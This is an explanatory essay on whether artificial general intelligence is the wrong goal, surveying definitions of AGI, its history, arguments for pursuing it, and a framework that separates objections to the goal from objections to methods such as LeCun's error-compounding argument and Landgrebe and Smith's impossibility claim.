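# Is artificial general intelligence the wrong goal? Objections to the aim and how they differ from objections to the methods

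## What AGI means, who aims at it and why

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an artificial intelligence (AI) system that matches or exceeds people across most or all cognitive tasks. Narrow AI handles a limited set of tasks. For example, AlphaGo, a program from the laboratory DeepMind, plays the board game Go better than any person but plays nothing else. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, fall between the two, and how close they are to AGI depends heavily on the definition. Superintelligence goes further than AGI and far exceeds the best people in nearly every cognitive task.

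For most of the history of computing, AGI was a distant hope. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google DeepMind, describes it as a "concrete next-decade target" for many of the largest AI organizations. Some critics doubt that present methods, above all the training of ever larger language models, will achieve it. Others object to the aim itself, whatever the method, because they think the idea is confused or a poor guide for research, or because they fear what such a machine would do and whom it would serve. Readers can judge an objection to the aim only if they know what the critic means by AGI.

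### The main definitions

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, gives the best-known definition in its charter: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition compares systems with humans in the labour market, so a system could qualify without resembling a human mind. A brilliant reasoner that needed constant supervision would not qualify, because it would lack autonomy. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a survey of the forecasting literature, points out that OpenAI doesn't specify which tasks count or how many make up "most". OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* also gives a looser definition, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans".

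Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter gave a definition at the abstract end of the range. Intelligence, they wrote in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They arrived at this definition after surveying some seventy informal ones from psychologists and AI researchers, and turned it into a measure called universal intelligence. It combines the rewards an agent would collect in every environment that a computer could in principle simulate into one number, giving simpler environments more weight. The scale runs from the simplest reactive agents up to AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter devised and that no computer can run.

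*An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) concedes that nobody can apply this measure directly to a real system. The measure also sets no threshold for AGI. Genewein and colleagues, including Legg and Hutter, use it only for orientation. By AGI they mean a system at roughly the median human level on most cognitive tasks, which is one region on a much longer scale.

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet shifted the emphasis from performance to learning. He defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how efficiently a system picks up new skills across some scope of tasks, given what was built into it and how much experience it has had. A program can become skilled at chess with enough practice data without being intelligent in this sense. Legg and Hutter's measure also penalizes slow learners, since an agent that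 takes longer to master an environment collects less reward there. But unlike Chollet's, it doesn't adjust for what an agent had built in at the start. Legg and Hutter were wary of such refinements. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they call adding resource limits to the definition "either superfluous, or wrong".

In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers led by Meredith Ringel Morris proposed grading AI systems by depth of performance and by breadth, which is either narrow or general, instead of treating AGI as a single threshold. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), an "emerging" system equals or is slightly better than an unskilled human, a "competent" one reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "expert" one the 90th, a "virtuoso" one the 99th, and a "superhuman" one outperforms all humans. AlphaGo counts as virtuoso narrow AI, and the chatbots of 2023 counted as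 emerging AGI.

Morris and her co-authors did not specify which tasks the scheme should use, how many a system must perform to count as general, or how to establish the comparison with humans, as a reporter noted in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*. Morris called the choice of tasks "an active area of research". *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, objects to treating generality as either-or and offers five degrees of it instead. Genewein and colleagues borrow Morris's levels but blur them. They equate their AGI with her "competent" level but describe it as median human performance, which is a lower standard than the performance of the median skilled adult.

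*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed definition so far. Its 33 authors include the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and the critic Gary Marcus. It defines an AGI as a system that at least equals a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each. The list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human cognition that psychologists built from more than a century of statistical work on test scores. The model yields ten domains, each worth 10% of the overall score, and 100% means AGI. Each domain is divided further. On-the-spot reasoning, for instance, gives four points for induction, two each for deduction and theory of mind (working out what other people believe), and one each for planning and adapting to unstated rules. Graders work from task descriptions with examples, so anyone can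 assess a system by hand using the best tests available at the time. OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored as follows.

| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
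| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Both models scored zero for memory storage, which matters more than its ten points suggest because neither could go on learning from experience after training ended. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system scoring 90% overall but zero for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend reporting the whole profile of scores. They admit that equal weights are one choice among many, and they leave out motor skills and touch. They also define AGI separately from economic value, because a narrow product such as the iPhone can earn billions. Their definition therefore differs from the profit threshold that OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly considered.

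Psychologists fixed the ten domains in advance, so a developer cannot quietly drop the ones in which a system does badly. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) singles this out as a strength but also identifies two weaknesses. A system that covers many domains may still cope badly with unfamiliar conditions, and the definition leaves unclear whether a system may rely on a person to prompt it. In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still showed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) still drew its figures for a frontier model from the same table. The latest score, 57%, is for a model released in August 2025, so it is weak evidence about the systems of late 2026.

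Google DeepMind has since taken a similar approach. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) lists ten faculties, including attention, metacognition (a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking) and social cognition, which Hendrycks and colleagues divide among other headings or omit. To profile each system's strengths and weaknesses, the paper proposes comparing it with a representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education, on tests that the system's developers have not seen. The profiles in the paper are hypothetical because good tests for several of the faculties do not yet exist.

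An objection to AGI under one definition may not apply equally under another. The worry that machines will take over paid work applies directly to AGI as OpenAI defines it, but only indirectly to AGI as defined by Hendrycks and colleagues, who deny that their score predicts automation. Similarly, proving that nobody could build or test an agent for all computable environments would not by itself show whether anyone could build or test a machine with the abilities of a well-educated adult.

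### From Dartmouth to a company mission

The aim of building AGI is older than the term. In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon proposed a summer workshop at Dartmouth College on the conjecture that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. The conjecture was not limited to particular tasks. The field's founders were also optimistic. Herbert Simon wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would do any work a man can do, and Minsky predicted in 1970 that machines would soon "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics", tell jokes and get into fights.

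When the predictions failed, funding agencies pressed for useful applications. By the 1990s many researchers avoided talk of human-level machines and worked on problems with verifiable results, such as speech recognition. The strategy succeeded commercially, and in chess it produced Deep Blue, the IBM system that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997.

According to Burnell and colleagues, the term "artificial general intelligence" was coined twice. Mark Gubrud used it in 1997, in a paper on nanotechnology and international security, for systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed" and could be used in place of people in almost any operation. Legg, who didn't know of Gubrud's paper, coined it again in 2001 as a title for a book that Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin published in 2007. Their definition included some self-understanding and "autonomous self-control",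 along with the ability to learn to solve problems that were unknown when the system was made. Several later definitions omit self-understanding.

People who were there give different, though compatible, accounts of why the term caught on. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American that it served researchers who thought their colleagues had lost sight of the field's original goal. Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology who worked in AI at the time, remembers it as "a pejorative" used to separate colleagues doing meaningful work from those supposedly wasting their time on limited problems, although work on some of those problems later helped advance the whole field.

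Definitions of AGI also gradually dropped physical tasks, as robots went on struggling with doorknobs and laundry long after computers had mastered hard calculation, a pattern roboticists call Moravec's paradox. Minsky's machine would have been able to grease a car, but Mitchell describes the later meaning as mastery of cognitive tasks, and then as whatever a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. Older tests of general intelligence also lost some of their authority. In 1950 Alan Turing proposed that a machine might try to pass as human in typed conversation, and for decades many took success at this as a strong sign of general intelligence. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* reports an experiment in which people talked for five minutes with another person and with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and picked the AI as the human 73% of the time.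 People continued to argue over what AGI is despite such results.

OpenAI made AGI a company mission in April 2018. The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) presented the new charter as a shift from asking how AI could best serve humanity to building machines smarter than people. The charter itself is worded more cautiously, giving the mission as ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity". OpenAI will try to build AGI directly, but would also consider the mission fulfilled if its work helped others achieve it.

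### Four ways of having the goal

To say that "AI aims at AGI" runs together at least four commitments, and an objection may defeat one and leave another standing.

AGI can be a scientific aim. This was partly Legg and Hutter's aim when they looked for a definition of intelligence that they could formalise. They wanted to know what general intelligence is, in any machine or animal. Success here means understanding general intelligence. There is no deadline, and researchers may learn as much from a failed attempt as from a working system.

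As an engineering target, AGI needs a specification and a test. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025), Adam Khoja, one of Hendrycks's co-authors, and Laura Hiscott sort the gaps in GPT-5's scores by the size of the advance each would need. They think ordinary engineering could close most of them, including those in visual reasoning and false statements from memory. Continual learning, they think, needs a breakthrough, though a smaller one than the invention of the transformer, the design on which language models rest. Khoja gives a 50% chance that some company will release a model that scores above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. These are one person's estimates and depend on every choice in the scoring, but no one could make them without a specification of the goal.

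A company's mission governs its finances, hiring and public promises. In its charter, OpenAI says it expects to need substantial resources. It also makes an unusual promise to stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first. This would typically apply once the project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The promise only makes sense for an organisation that treats AGI as an event it must steer, since a laboratory with a purely scientific interest would have no rivals to assist in this way.

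Governments may also include AGI in their policies. Japan's Fifth Generation Computer project, which began in the early 1980s with a ten-year schedule, aimed among other things to build a machine that could carry on a casual conversation. It never met its goals. More recently, some governments have referred to AGI in official strategies, where the choice of definition has legal effects. Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, told Scientific American that a regulation to fit every definition is "simply impossible". Governments also spend other people's money and can compel obedience, so they have to justify pursuing AGI in ways that a curious scientist does not.

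### The case for the goal

Defenders of AGI give four main reasons, and they do not all support the same commitment.

1. One system could serve every purpose. Genewein and colleagues call AGI a "pluripotent technology" that people could apply in virtually every domain of cognitive work, and Burnell and colleagues expect it to speed up scientific discovery, raise productivity and provide universal assistants and personalised learning. In medicine, AI systems already set rival hypotheses against one another in the search for new uses of existing drugs. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has spoken of "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", a phrase that Khoja and Hiscott quote. Part of the argument concerns copying. Engineers can duplicate a trained system together with everything it has learned, and the price of running it falls: if computing costs drop fourfold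 a year, which Genewein and colleagues consider a conservative estimate, a workload that costs a billion dollars today would cost about a quarter of a million in six years and just under a thousand in ten. They add their own cautions. More advanced systems may need far more computation, AGI might turn out to be a "normal technology" on the scale of the internet, and not even a superintelligence would certainly cure ageing. This reason favours AGI over a collection of narrow systems only so far as generality itself does some of the work.

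2. A shared aim keeps a fragmented field together. Researchers on vision, language, planning and robotics can easily lose touch with one another's problems, and a common destination gives them a way to ask whether separate successes add up to anything. Mitchell's account of the term's origin fits this reason well, since the people who took it up wanted to recall colleagues to the founders' purpose. Burnell and colleagues make a related claim when they offer their ten faculties as a "practical roadmap". Bryson's recollection tells against it: a goal that ranks half the field as second-rate may divide more than it unites. The reason is also conditional on agreement about the destination, and the definitions above agree only roughly.

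3. Building a mind is a way to understand minds. A theory of memory or reasoning that engineers can turn into a working system has passed a test that a verbal theory never faces, and a system with all the cognitive capabilities of a person would, for Burnell and colleagues, mark "a philosophical milestone". The reason belongs to the scientific aim, and it sits awkwardly with how most laboratories now define the goal. Burnell and colleagues deliberately assess what a system can accomplish and stay neutral on how. Morris and her co-authors did the same, though Morris grants that there are "important scientific questions" about whether language models replicate anything humanlike. A machine could therefore reach AGI under these definitions by means so foreign to human thought that psychologists learned little from it.

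4. Careful people should be at the front. OpenAI argues in its charter that it must itself be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to influence what AGI does to society, because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". In OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* the company adds that its best safety work has come from working with its most capable models, so that research on safety and on capability often has to advance together. This is a reason for a particular organisation to join the pursuit, and it would hold even for someone who wished that nobody had started. It rests on a prediction that others will build AGI anyway, and on the organisation's confidence that it is more careful than they are.

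### Where things stand in late 2026

The laboratories have begun to describe their aims in terms besides AGI. According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), OpenAI put less weight on the term in principles that its chief executive, Sam Altman, published in April 2026. In *Built for broad benefit*, OpenAI says it expects AI that does AI research to determine the pace of progress within a few years. At Google DeepMind, Genewein and colleagues are already mapping the routes from AGI to superintelligence. Their examples of what AI systems did in 2026, at high cost, include constructing a proof about a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow; producing hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch; translating a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks; and finding nearly a thousand security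 flaws in the Linux kernel and drafting repairs. Several of these reports come from the companies that built the systems. Genewein and colleagues judge current models superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough to count as AGI. Some computer scientists had argued well before this that large language models already amount to AGI, as Scientific American reported.

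## How to tell an objection to the goal from an objection to the method

Whether language models can lead to AGI is a separate question from whether AGI is worth pursuing. Someone can think language models are a dead end and still want AGI badly, or expect them to reach AGI within a few years and wish everybody would stop. Yet much of the public argument about AGI is about language models. Enthusiasts point to what the latest model can do, sceptics point to what it still gets wrong, and both judge the whole pursuit of AGI by the model's performance. Critics often don't make clear which question they are addressing, and many mix several objections in one essay.

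### Three questions to put to an objection

The change-of-method test is to ask whether an objection would remain if a different method reached AGI. The complaint that language models invent facts would no longer apply if AGI were built from another kind of program that didn't invent facts, so it is an objection to the method. A critic who thinks that people should never hand over the care of the dying to machines would have just as much reason to object to AGI built that way, so this is an objection to the goal.

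One test is to ask whether anything would still be wrong if AGI did what people intend, hurt nobody, and took little money, energy or effort away from other research. Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, thought there were things computers ought not to do even if they could, so such a system would not have satisfied him. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligence would kill everyone, would have far less to object to. That does not weaken their objection, because if nobody knows how to make AGI safe, the danger is a reason not to aim at it now, even if a safe AGI would be welcome.

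One way to classify an objection is to ask whether a better definition, a later date or a different builder would remove it. If a better definition would, the critic objects to the concept. Goldfeder and colleagues doubt that general intelligence is clear enough to be a goal. In Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*, the engineer Arseny Moskvichev similarly says, "The problem is that we don't know what we want." If waiting would remove the objection, it concerns timing. If a different builder would, or giving more people a say in the decision, it concerns legitimacy. Salvaggio (2025), in *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*, points out that labour unions have had little part in the project, even though most of its promoters agree that it will transform labour. If none of these changes would remove the objection, as with Weizenbaum's,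 it is about value.

The questions don't always have clear answers. Someone who thinks the concept of AGI is confused can hardly say what would follow if another method reached it, because on that view nobody could tell whether a method had reached it. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that mathematics rules out AGI on any computer. Strictly, this is an objection to method, since a single working AGI would refute it, but it covers every method at once. Other objections apply to every method anyone now knows how to use. Until someone finds a better method, they count in practice against pursuing AGI, even though they would fail the change-of-method test.

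The same person may also raise different kinds of objection. *Beyond big models*, Brodsky's article for IBM, reports an interview with Francesca Rossi, an IBM researcher and past president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). Rossi doubts that bigger neural networks will be enough for AGI, because they "truly understand" too little, which is an objection to the method. She also says that if AGI implies replacing people, she would rather have AI that augments human intelligence. This second objection would still apply if the networks worked perfectly, but it depends on how AGI is defined, since she might not object to a system that matched people at everything and worked only as their assistant.

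### LeCun's argument that errors compound

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning and for years the chief AI scientist at Meta, has put forward the best-known mathematical objection to language models. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word, and chooses each token in the light of those before it. Engineers call such a model autoregressive. LeCun's reasoning appears in posts reproduced on a Japanese notes page, Scrapbox's *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, whose title means roughly "autoregressive language models are bound to err". Let e be the probability that any given token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

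(1 − e)^n

With an error rate of one in a hundred per token, a 100-token answer has a 0.99^100, or about 37%, chance of being right. For a 1,000-token answer, the chance is about one in 23,000. LeCun grants that better training can lower the error rate, but he thinks it can't remove the problem. At an error rate of one in a thousand, the chance is again about 37% when the answer reaches 1,000 tokens.

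At an error rate of e per token, the chance of a correct answer falls to one half after about 0.69/e tokens, so cutting the error rate tenfold lets the model write about ten times as much before reaching that point. The formula limits how long a reliable answer can be at a given error rate, but not how far engineers can lower that rate. So even if its assumptions hold, it doesn't show that the models are "doomed", as LeCun has called them.

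The assumptions are also doubtful. According to PPC Land, LeCun's slides for a seminar at New York University include the condition "assuming independence of errors". *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) reports that LeCun himself called this a strong assumption in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. Independence means that a mistake is equally likely at every token, whatever has happened so far. Suppose instead that mistakes cluster, as they would if a model went wrong mainly on hard questions, so that nine in ten 100-token answers contain no wrong tokens and the tenth contains ten. The average is still one wrong token in a hundred, but the chance of a flawless answer is 90% instead of 37%.

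The formula also assumes that errors are never corrected. A model that writes out its reasoning can reach a wrong intermediate result and correct it before giving an answer. If a model goes wrong with probability 1 in 100 at each token and, once wrong, recovers with probability 1 in 10 at each token, it will be right about 91% of the time, however long it writes. Fridman suggested something like this in the interview when he asked LeCun whether training might pull a model back towards the truth.

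Outside checks also help. A model that succeeds 37% of the time has about a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts, and a proof checker that can recognise a correct answer will pick it out. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts LeCun's algebra and asks whether trained systems with such a checker behave as the formula predicts, or whether a model in which errors are recoverable fits the data better.

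Reports from 2026 suggest that AI systems can recover from their errors. For example, Genewein and colleagues cite an AI's translation of a 500,000-line program into another language in under two weeks. At ten tokens a line, that is about five million tokens. If errors were independent and permanent, a 50% chance of getting every token right would require an error rate of about one in seven million. The AI much more likely ran the code, found faults and fixed them. This evidence is limited because companies choose which successes to publicise, and a useful translation need not be perfect. LeCun could still be right that errors make language models too unreliable for many long tasks, but the simple formula poorly describes systems that can test their own work.

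LeCun's criticism of LLMs is an objection to the method and doesn't bear on whether AGI is worth having. He proposes another method, which is to build models that write just as fluently without being autoregressive. Fortune (2025) reports his view that nobody will reach human-level AI "by just scaling up LLMs". If he is right, laboratories should spend their money on something else, but people who dread AGI have more reason to worry if scaling can reach it.

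### Marcus, Chollet and Dreyfus

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of language models, thinks neural networks need to be combined with symbolic AI, in which programs manipulate explicit symbols according to rules. LeCun and Jacob Browning have replied that this is unnecessary because a neural network can learn to handle symbols by itself. Brodsky describes a hybrid IBM project in which a language model might generate an answer and a symbolic component might check whether it makes logical sense. Marcus co-wrote the definition of AGI by Hendrycks and colleagues. This doesn't prove that he wants AGI, since a critic may define a target to show how far away it is, but his case against language models depends on there being a meaningful target that they fail to reach.

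François Chollet's objection follows from his definition of intelligence as the efficient acquisition of skills. A language model has many skills, but it needed an enormous amount of training data to acquire them. In 2019 Chollet released a test, ARC-AGI, in which a system sees a few examples of coloured squares on a grid, works out the rule behind them and applies it to a new grid. Each puzzle uses a new rule, so an ability to learn should help more than a store of old skills. Chollet named the test after the goal, and a different kind of program that learned as efficiently as a person would fully answer his objection.

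The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus is the classic example of a critic whom readers take to be attacking the goal. He wrote *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* for the RAND Corporation in 1965 and *What Computers Can't Do* in 1972, when Herbert Simon, Marvin Minsky and most of their colleagues were trying to build intelligence out of explicit facts and rules. Dreyfus argued that this method could not work. In his view, skilled drivers and chess players do not follow rules, even unconsciously. They see what to do because they have a body, long practice and a sense of what matters. He thought adding more rules would not help, because the program would then need further rules for when to apply each one. He compared his opponents' reports of progress to the claim of a man who climbs a tree and thinks he is on his way to the moon.

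Dreyfus's main argument is against a research programme, so it is an objection to the method. He accepted that people might in principle make an intelligent artificial agent if it had a body and its components were enough like ours. He was later more sympathetic to neural networks because they do without explicit rules, though he doubted that they would generalise as people do unless they shared human needs and a human kind of body. The title *What Computers Can't Do* could be read as a broader objection, and Dreyfus did have one worry about value, that people would come to think of themselves as machines.

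Researchers who share his emphasis on the body usually treat it as advice about method. According to the chapter on embodied AI in AAAI's (2025) panel report on the future of AI research, a passive observer of text or video cannot learn how to act in the world. The same chapter finds no intrinsic obstacle, so far, to embodied agents reaching or exceeding human level.

### An objection to timing

Kriuk (2026), in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, argues that the field is trying to skip a stage between narrow AI and AGI, in which systems configure themselves. One section of the book is titled "Why Direct Pursuit Is Premature". Engineers now choose a model's hyperparameters, which include its architecture, its learning rate (how large a step it takes at each update), its training schedule and dozens of other settings, and they choose many of them again when the task changes. An adaptive system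 would need no such settings from people and would still perform competitively across a varied set of tasks.

Kriuk names three properties that a bridge to AGI must have. The first is coverage, the variety of tasks a system can handle, and here he calls scaling "triumphant". The second is adapting to new tasks without human help. He sees only partial progress on this, because somebody still has to write the prompt, choose the data for further training or decide which documents the model should look up. The third is a system's ability to change its own structure. He sees almost no progress on this, because a large language model remains a large language model even when a simple decision tree would solve the problem better.

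He proposes an index to measure progress:

α = (1 − h/h_max) × ρ

Here h is the number of settings that people must choose for a typical task, h_max is the number for a system that experts tune by hand, and ρ is the system's performance divided by the hand-tuned system's. A system that needs 5 settings instead of 50 and performs 95% as well scores 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.86. Kriuk admits that the index is crude and that developers could game it by moving choices from use to training. The book reports no experiments, so its claim that self-configuration must come before AGI rests on argument alone.

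That claim is less secure than the distinction behind it. Kriuk counts learning from examples in a prompt as one way for a system to reconfigure itself, and language models already learn this way. Scaling may therefore produce some of the adaptivity that he contrasts with it. If a scaled-up model reached AGI without passing through his intermediate stage, his objection would fail.

A later date would also remove this objection, so it belongs under timing. Kriuk wants researchers to build adaptive systems first, which he calls "the road itself" from narrow to general intelligence. But he also writes that scaling and adaptation are competing hypotheses about "what the destination is", and by general systems he means ones that form their own goals. Neither OpenAI's definition nor that of Hendrycks and colleagues requires this. A reader could accept Kriuk's order of work and still object strongly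 to machines that choose their own goals, but that would not be Kriuk's objection.

### What AI researchers told AAAI

People on both sides cite the survey that AAAI carried out for the same report, published in March 2025. Of the 475 respondents, 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research. About a fifth were students, and just over half were in North America. Salvaggio quotes the result on method, that 76% thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. According to RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* (2025), 84% thought neural networks alone would not be enough.

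The survey also touched on the goal by asking about priorities. 77% chose designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over "the direct pursuit of AGI", and van der Weij reports that the remaining 23% preferred direct pursuit. A respondent might choose the first option because she thinks AGI worthless, thinks it too risky for now, or believes that reliable systems are the surest way to reach it. The word "direct" makes the last reading quite natural. The result therefore doesn't show that three quarters of AI researchers reject AGI as a goal.

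Other answers also count against a wholesale rejection of AGI. The Decoder reports that 70% of respondents opposed halting research until safety mechanisms existed. If the same people answered both questions, at least 47% of them put risk and benefit ahead of AGI but opposed a halt. The article also reports that 82% wanted AGI built by private companies to come under public control. That is a view about legitimacy, and someone who very much wants AGI could hold it.

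The 76% and 77% may be shares of a group smaller than 475, because respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. A little over 55% chose reasoning and 31% chose embodied AI. Those who answered the AGI questions may also have had stronger views on AGI than the rest. Academics outnumbered corporate researchers by more than three to one, although companies build the largest models. Respondents were also judging the approaches of early 2025, before GPT-5 appeared. The survey is good evidence that many researchers doubted the method at that time, but much weaker evidence about how many reject the goal.

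### Where some well-known objections fall

Applied to nine named objections, the three questions give the following results.

| Objection | Remains if another method reaches AGI? | Remains if AGI is safe and cheap? | What would remove it | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun: errors compound, token by token | No | No | A model that is not autoregressive, or one that recovers from errors | Method |
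| Marcus: neural networks need symbolic reasoning | No | No | A hybrid system | Method |
| Dreyfus: rules cannot capture human know-how | No | No | An embodied agent that does without rules | Method |
| Landgrebe and Smith: mathematics rules AGI out | No | No | Any working AGI | Method, for every computer |
| Kriuk: adaptive systems must come first | No, whether or not it went through the adaptive stage | No | A later date | Timing |
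| Yudkowsky and Soares: superintelligence would kill everyone | Yes, unless people could control the result | Mostly no | A delay long enough to learn control | Timing |
| Goldfeder and colleagues: generality is unclear | Hard to say | Hard to say | A better definition | Concept |
| Weizenbaum: some things are not for machines to do | Yes | Yes | None of the three changes | Value |
| Salvaggio: those affected have little say | Yes | Yes | A wider say in setting the goal | Legitimacy |

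Critics of AGI often cite a method's failure as evidence against the goal. If language models stalled tomorrow, people who want AGI would look for another route, as LeCun and Marcus already do. A stall would matter to an investor or a minister who had counted on quick success, and Salvaggio is right to use the 76% to warn policymakers against promises that AGI is imminent. But a stall would not support his separate complaint about who gets a say, which would be just as serious if AGI were two years away.

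Defenders make the opposite mistake when they cite a method's success as a defense of the goal. A machine that translates half a million lines of code gives LeCun a reason to revise his formula, but it gives Weizenbaum no reason to change his mind, and Yudkowsky and Soares would take it as bad news. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, shows that people can be confident in the method and still worry about the result. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), AI safety researchers averaged 3.57 on the statement that existing machine-learning paradigms can produce AGI, while academics and engineers averaged 2.4 or lower. The safety researchers also agreed more strongly than any other group, averaging 4.71, that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

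## Whether the impossibility of AGI would make it a bad goal

Some critics argue that nobody will ever build AGI, by any method. If they are right, searching for a better method is as hopeless as scaling language models. But they give no reason to think AGI would be bad to have. They even weaken some of the reasons others give, since AGI can't kill people or take their jobs if it can't exist. Landgrebe and Smith, for instance, subtitled their book on the subject *AI without Fear*.

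To conclude that AGI is the wrong goal, these critics need a further premise about what happens when people pursue something they can't reach. Their case would therefore fail if AGI were possible, or if it were impossible but still worth aiming at.

### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) restate the four-premise argument of their book and answer its critics.

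1. Human intelligence is the product of a complex system, the human organism in its natural and social surroundings. "Complex" means more than complicated here. Such a system evolves, its parts depend on one another, it never settles into equilibrium, and the range of states open to it keeps changing.
2. Mathematics can model complex systems only partially, approximately and for limited purposes.
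3. Computers run algorithms, and algorithms implement mathematical models. Without an adequate model, more computing power doesn't help.
4. A partial model is not enough, because intelligence needs the whole system to work. Landgrebe and Smith point to intoxication and neurological illness, in which a partial fault already impairs the mind.

They conclude that no machine will ever achieve AGI. The technical core of their argument is ergodicity. A process is ergodic if the average over one long run equals the average over all possible runs. They borrow the example of a gamble that isn't ergodic, in which each round multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. Average wealth across all players grows by 5% a round, but a typical player loses about 5% a round. After 100 rounds, the average is about 130 times the original stake, while the median player has half a cent left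 of every dollar.

Machine learning's guarantees hold only if new data come from the same distribution as the training data. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human behaviour and its surroundings are non-ergodic, so new situations will always differ from old ones and the guarantees will never hold.

Non-ergodicity alone doesn't have this consequence. Imagine a bag with equal numbers of two kinds of coin, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands heads 10% of the time. Someone draws a coin and keeps tossing it. The long-run share of heads will be 90% or 10%, while the average over all possible draws is 50%, so the process is non-ergodic. But anyone who watches fifty tosses will know which coin it is and can predict the rest well. The argument depends on the claim that human behaviour has too few recurring patterns to learn from, and the mathematics of ergodicity doesn't establish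 that. A system may also work even if nothing guarantees that it will.

Rapaport (2023), a colleague of Smith's at the University at Buffalo, reviews Landgrebe and Smith's book in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* He distinguishes two meanings of the claim that complex systems "cannot" be modelled. It may mean that nobody now knows a way to model them, or that no way can exist. Landgrebe and Smith claim the stronger meaning and compare their result to the halting problem, where it has been proved that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. But they offer no such proof, relying instead on the judgement of physicists such as Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg that the necessary revolution in mathematics will not come. Rapaport also doubts that AGI requires emulating the brain. People act on incomplete models of the world and make mistakes,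 so a machine with incomplete models might do as well.

### Their answers to two objections

One objection is that brains are physical systems and computers can simulate physical systems. Its strongest version relies on a principle the physicist David Deutsch proposed in 1985, that a universal quantum computer can perfectly simulate any finite physical system. Landgrebe and Smith reply that this is a conjecture and not a theorem. A simulation would also need the equations and starting state of roughly 10^26 interacting particles and their surroundings, and nobody can measure all that. They add that even an exact simulation of one brain would follow a single course of events and could not predict an open environment.

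Their point about measurement is sound, but it narrows their claim. They accept that a computer could run a model of a brain, and deny only that anyone can obtain such a model. They call this "in-practice unobtainability", which is weaker than mathematical impossibility. Their point about prediction fails because people can't predict an open environment either. An exact simulation of a well-educated adult would meet Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI without predicting anything better than people do.

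The other objection is that rising benchmark scores show machines becoming more general. Landgrebe and Smith answer that the benchmarks are unreliable. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems on which the best systems scored nearly 80%. OpenAI announced in February 2026 that it would stop reporting results on it. It had audited 138 problems that a strong model did not consistently solve and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. It also found that models from several developers could reproduce some of the reference solutions, probably because these had been in their training data. Leading models scored about 23% on SWE-bench Pro, which draws on private code, when it was released in 2025, though its problems are also harder.

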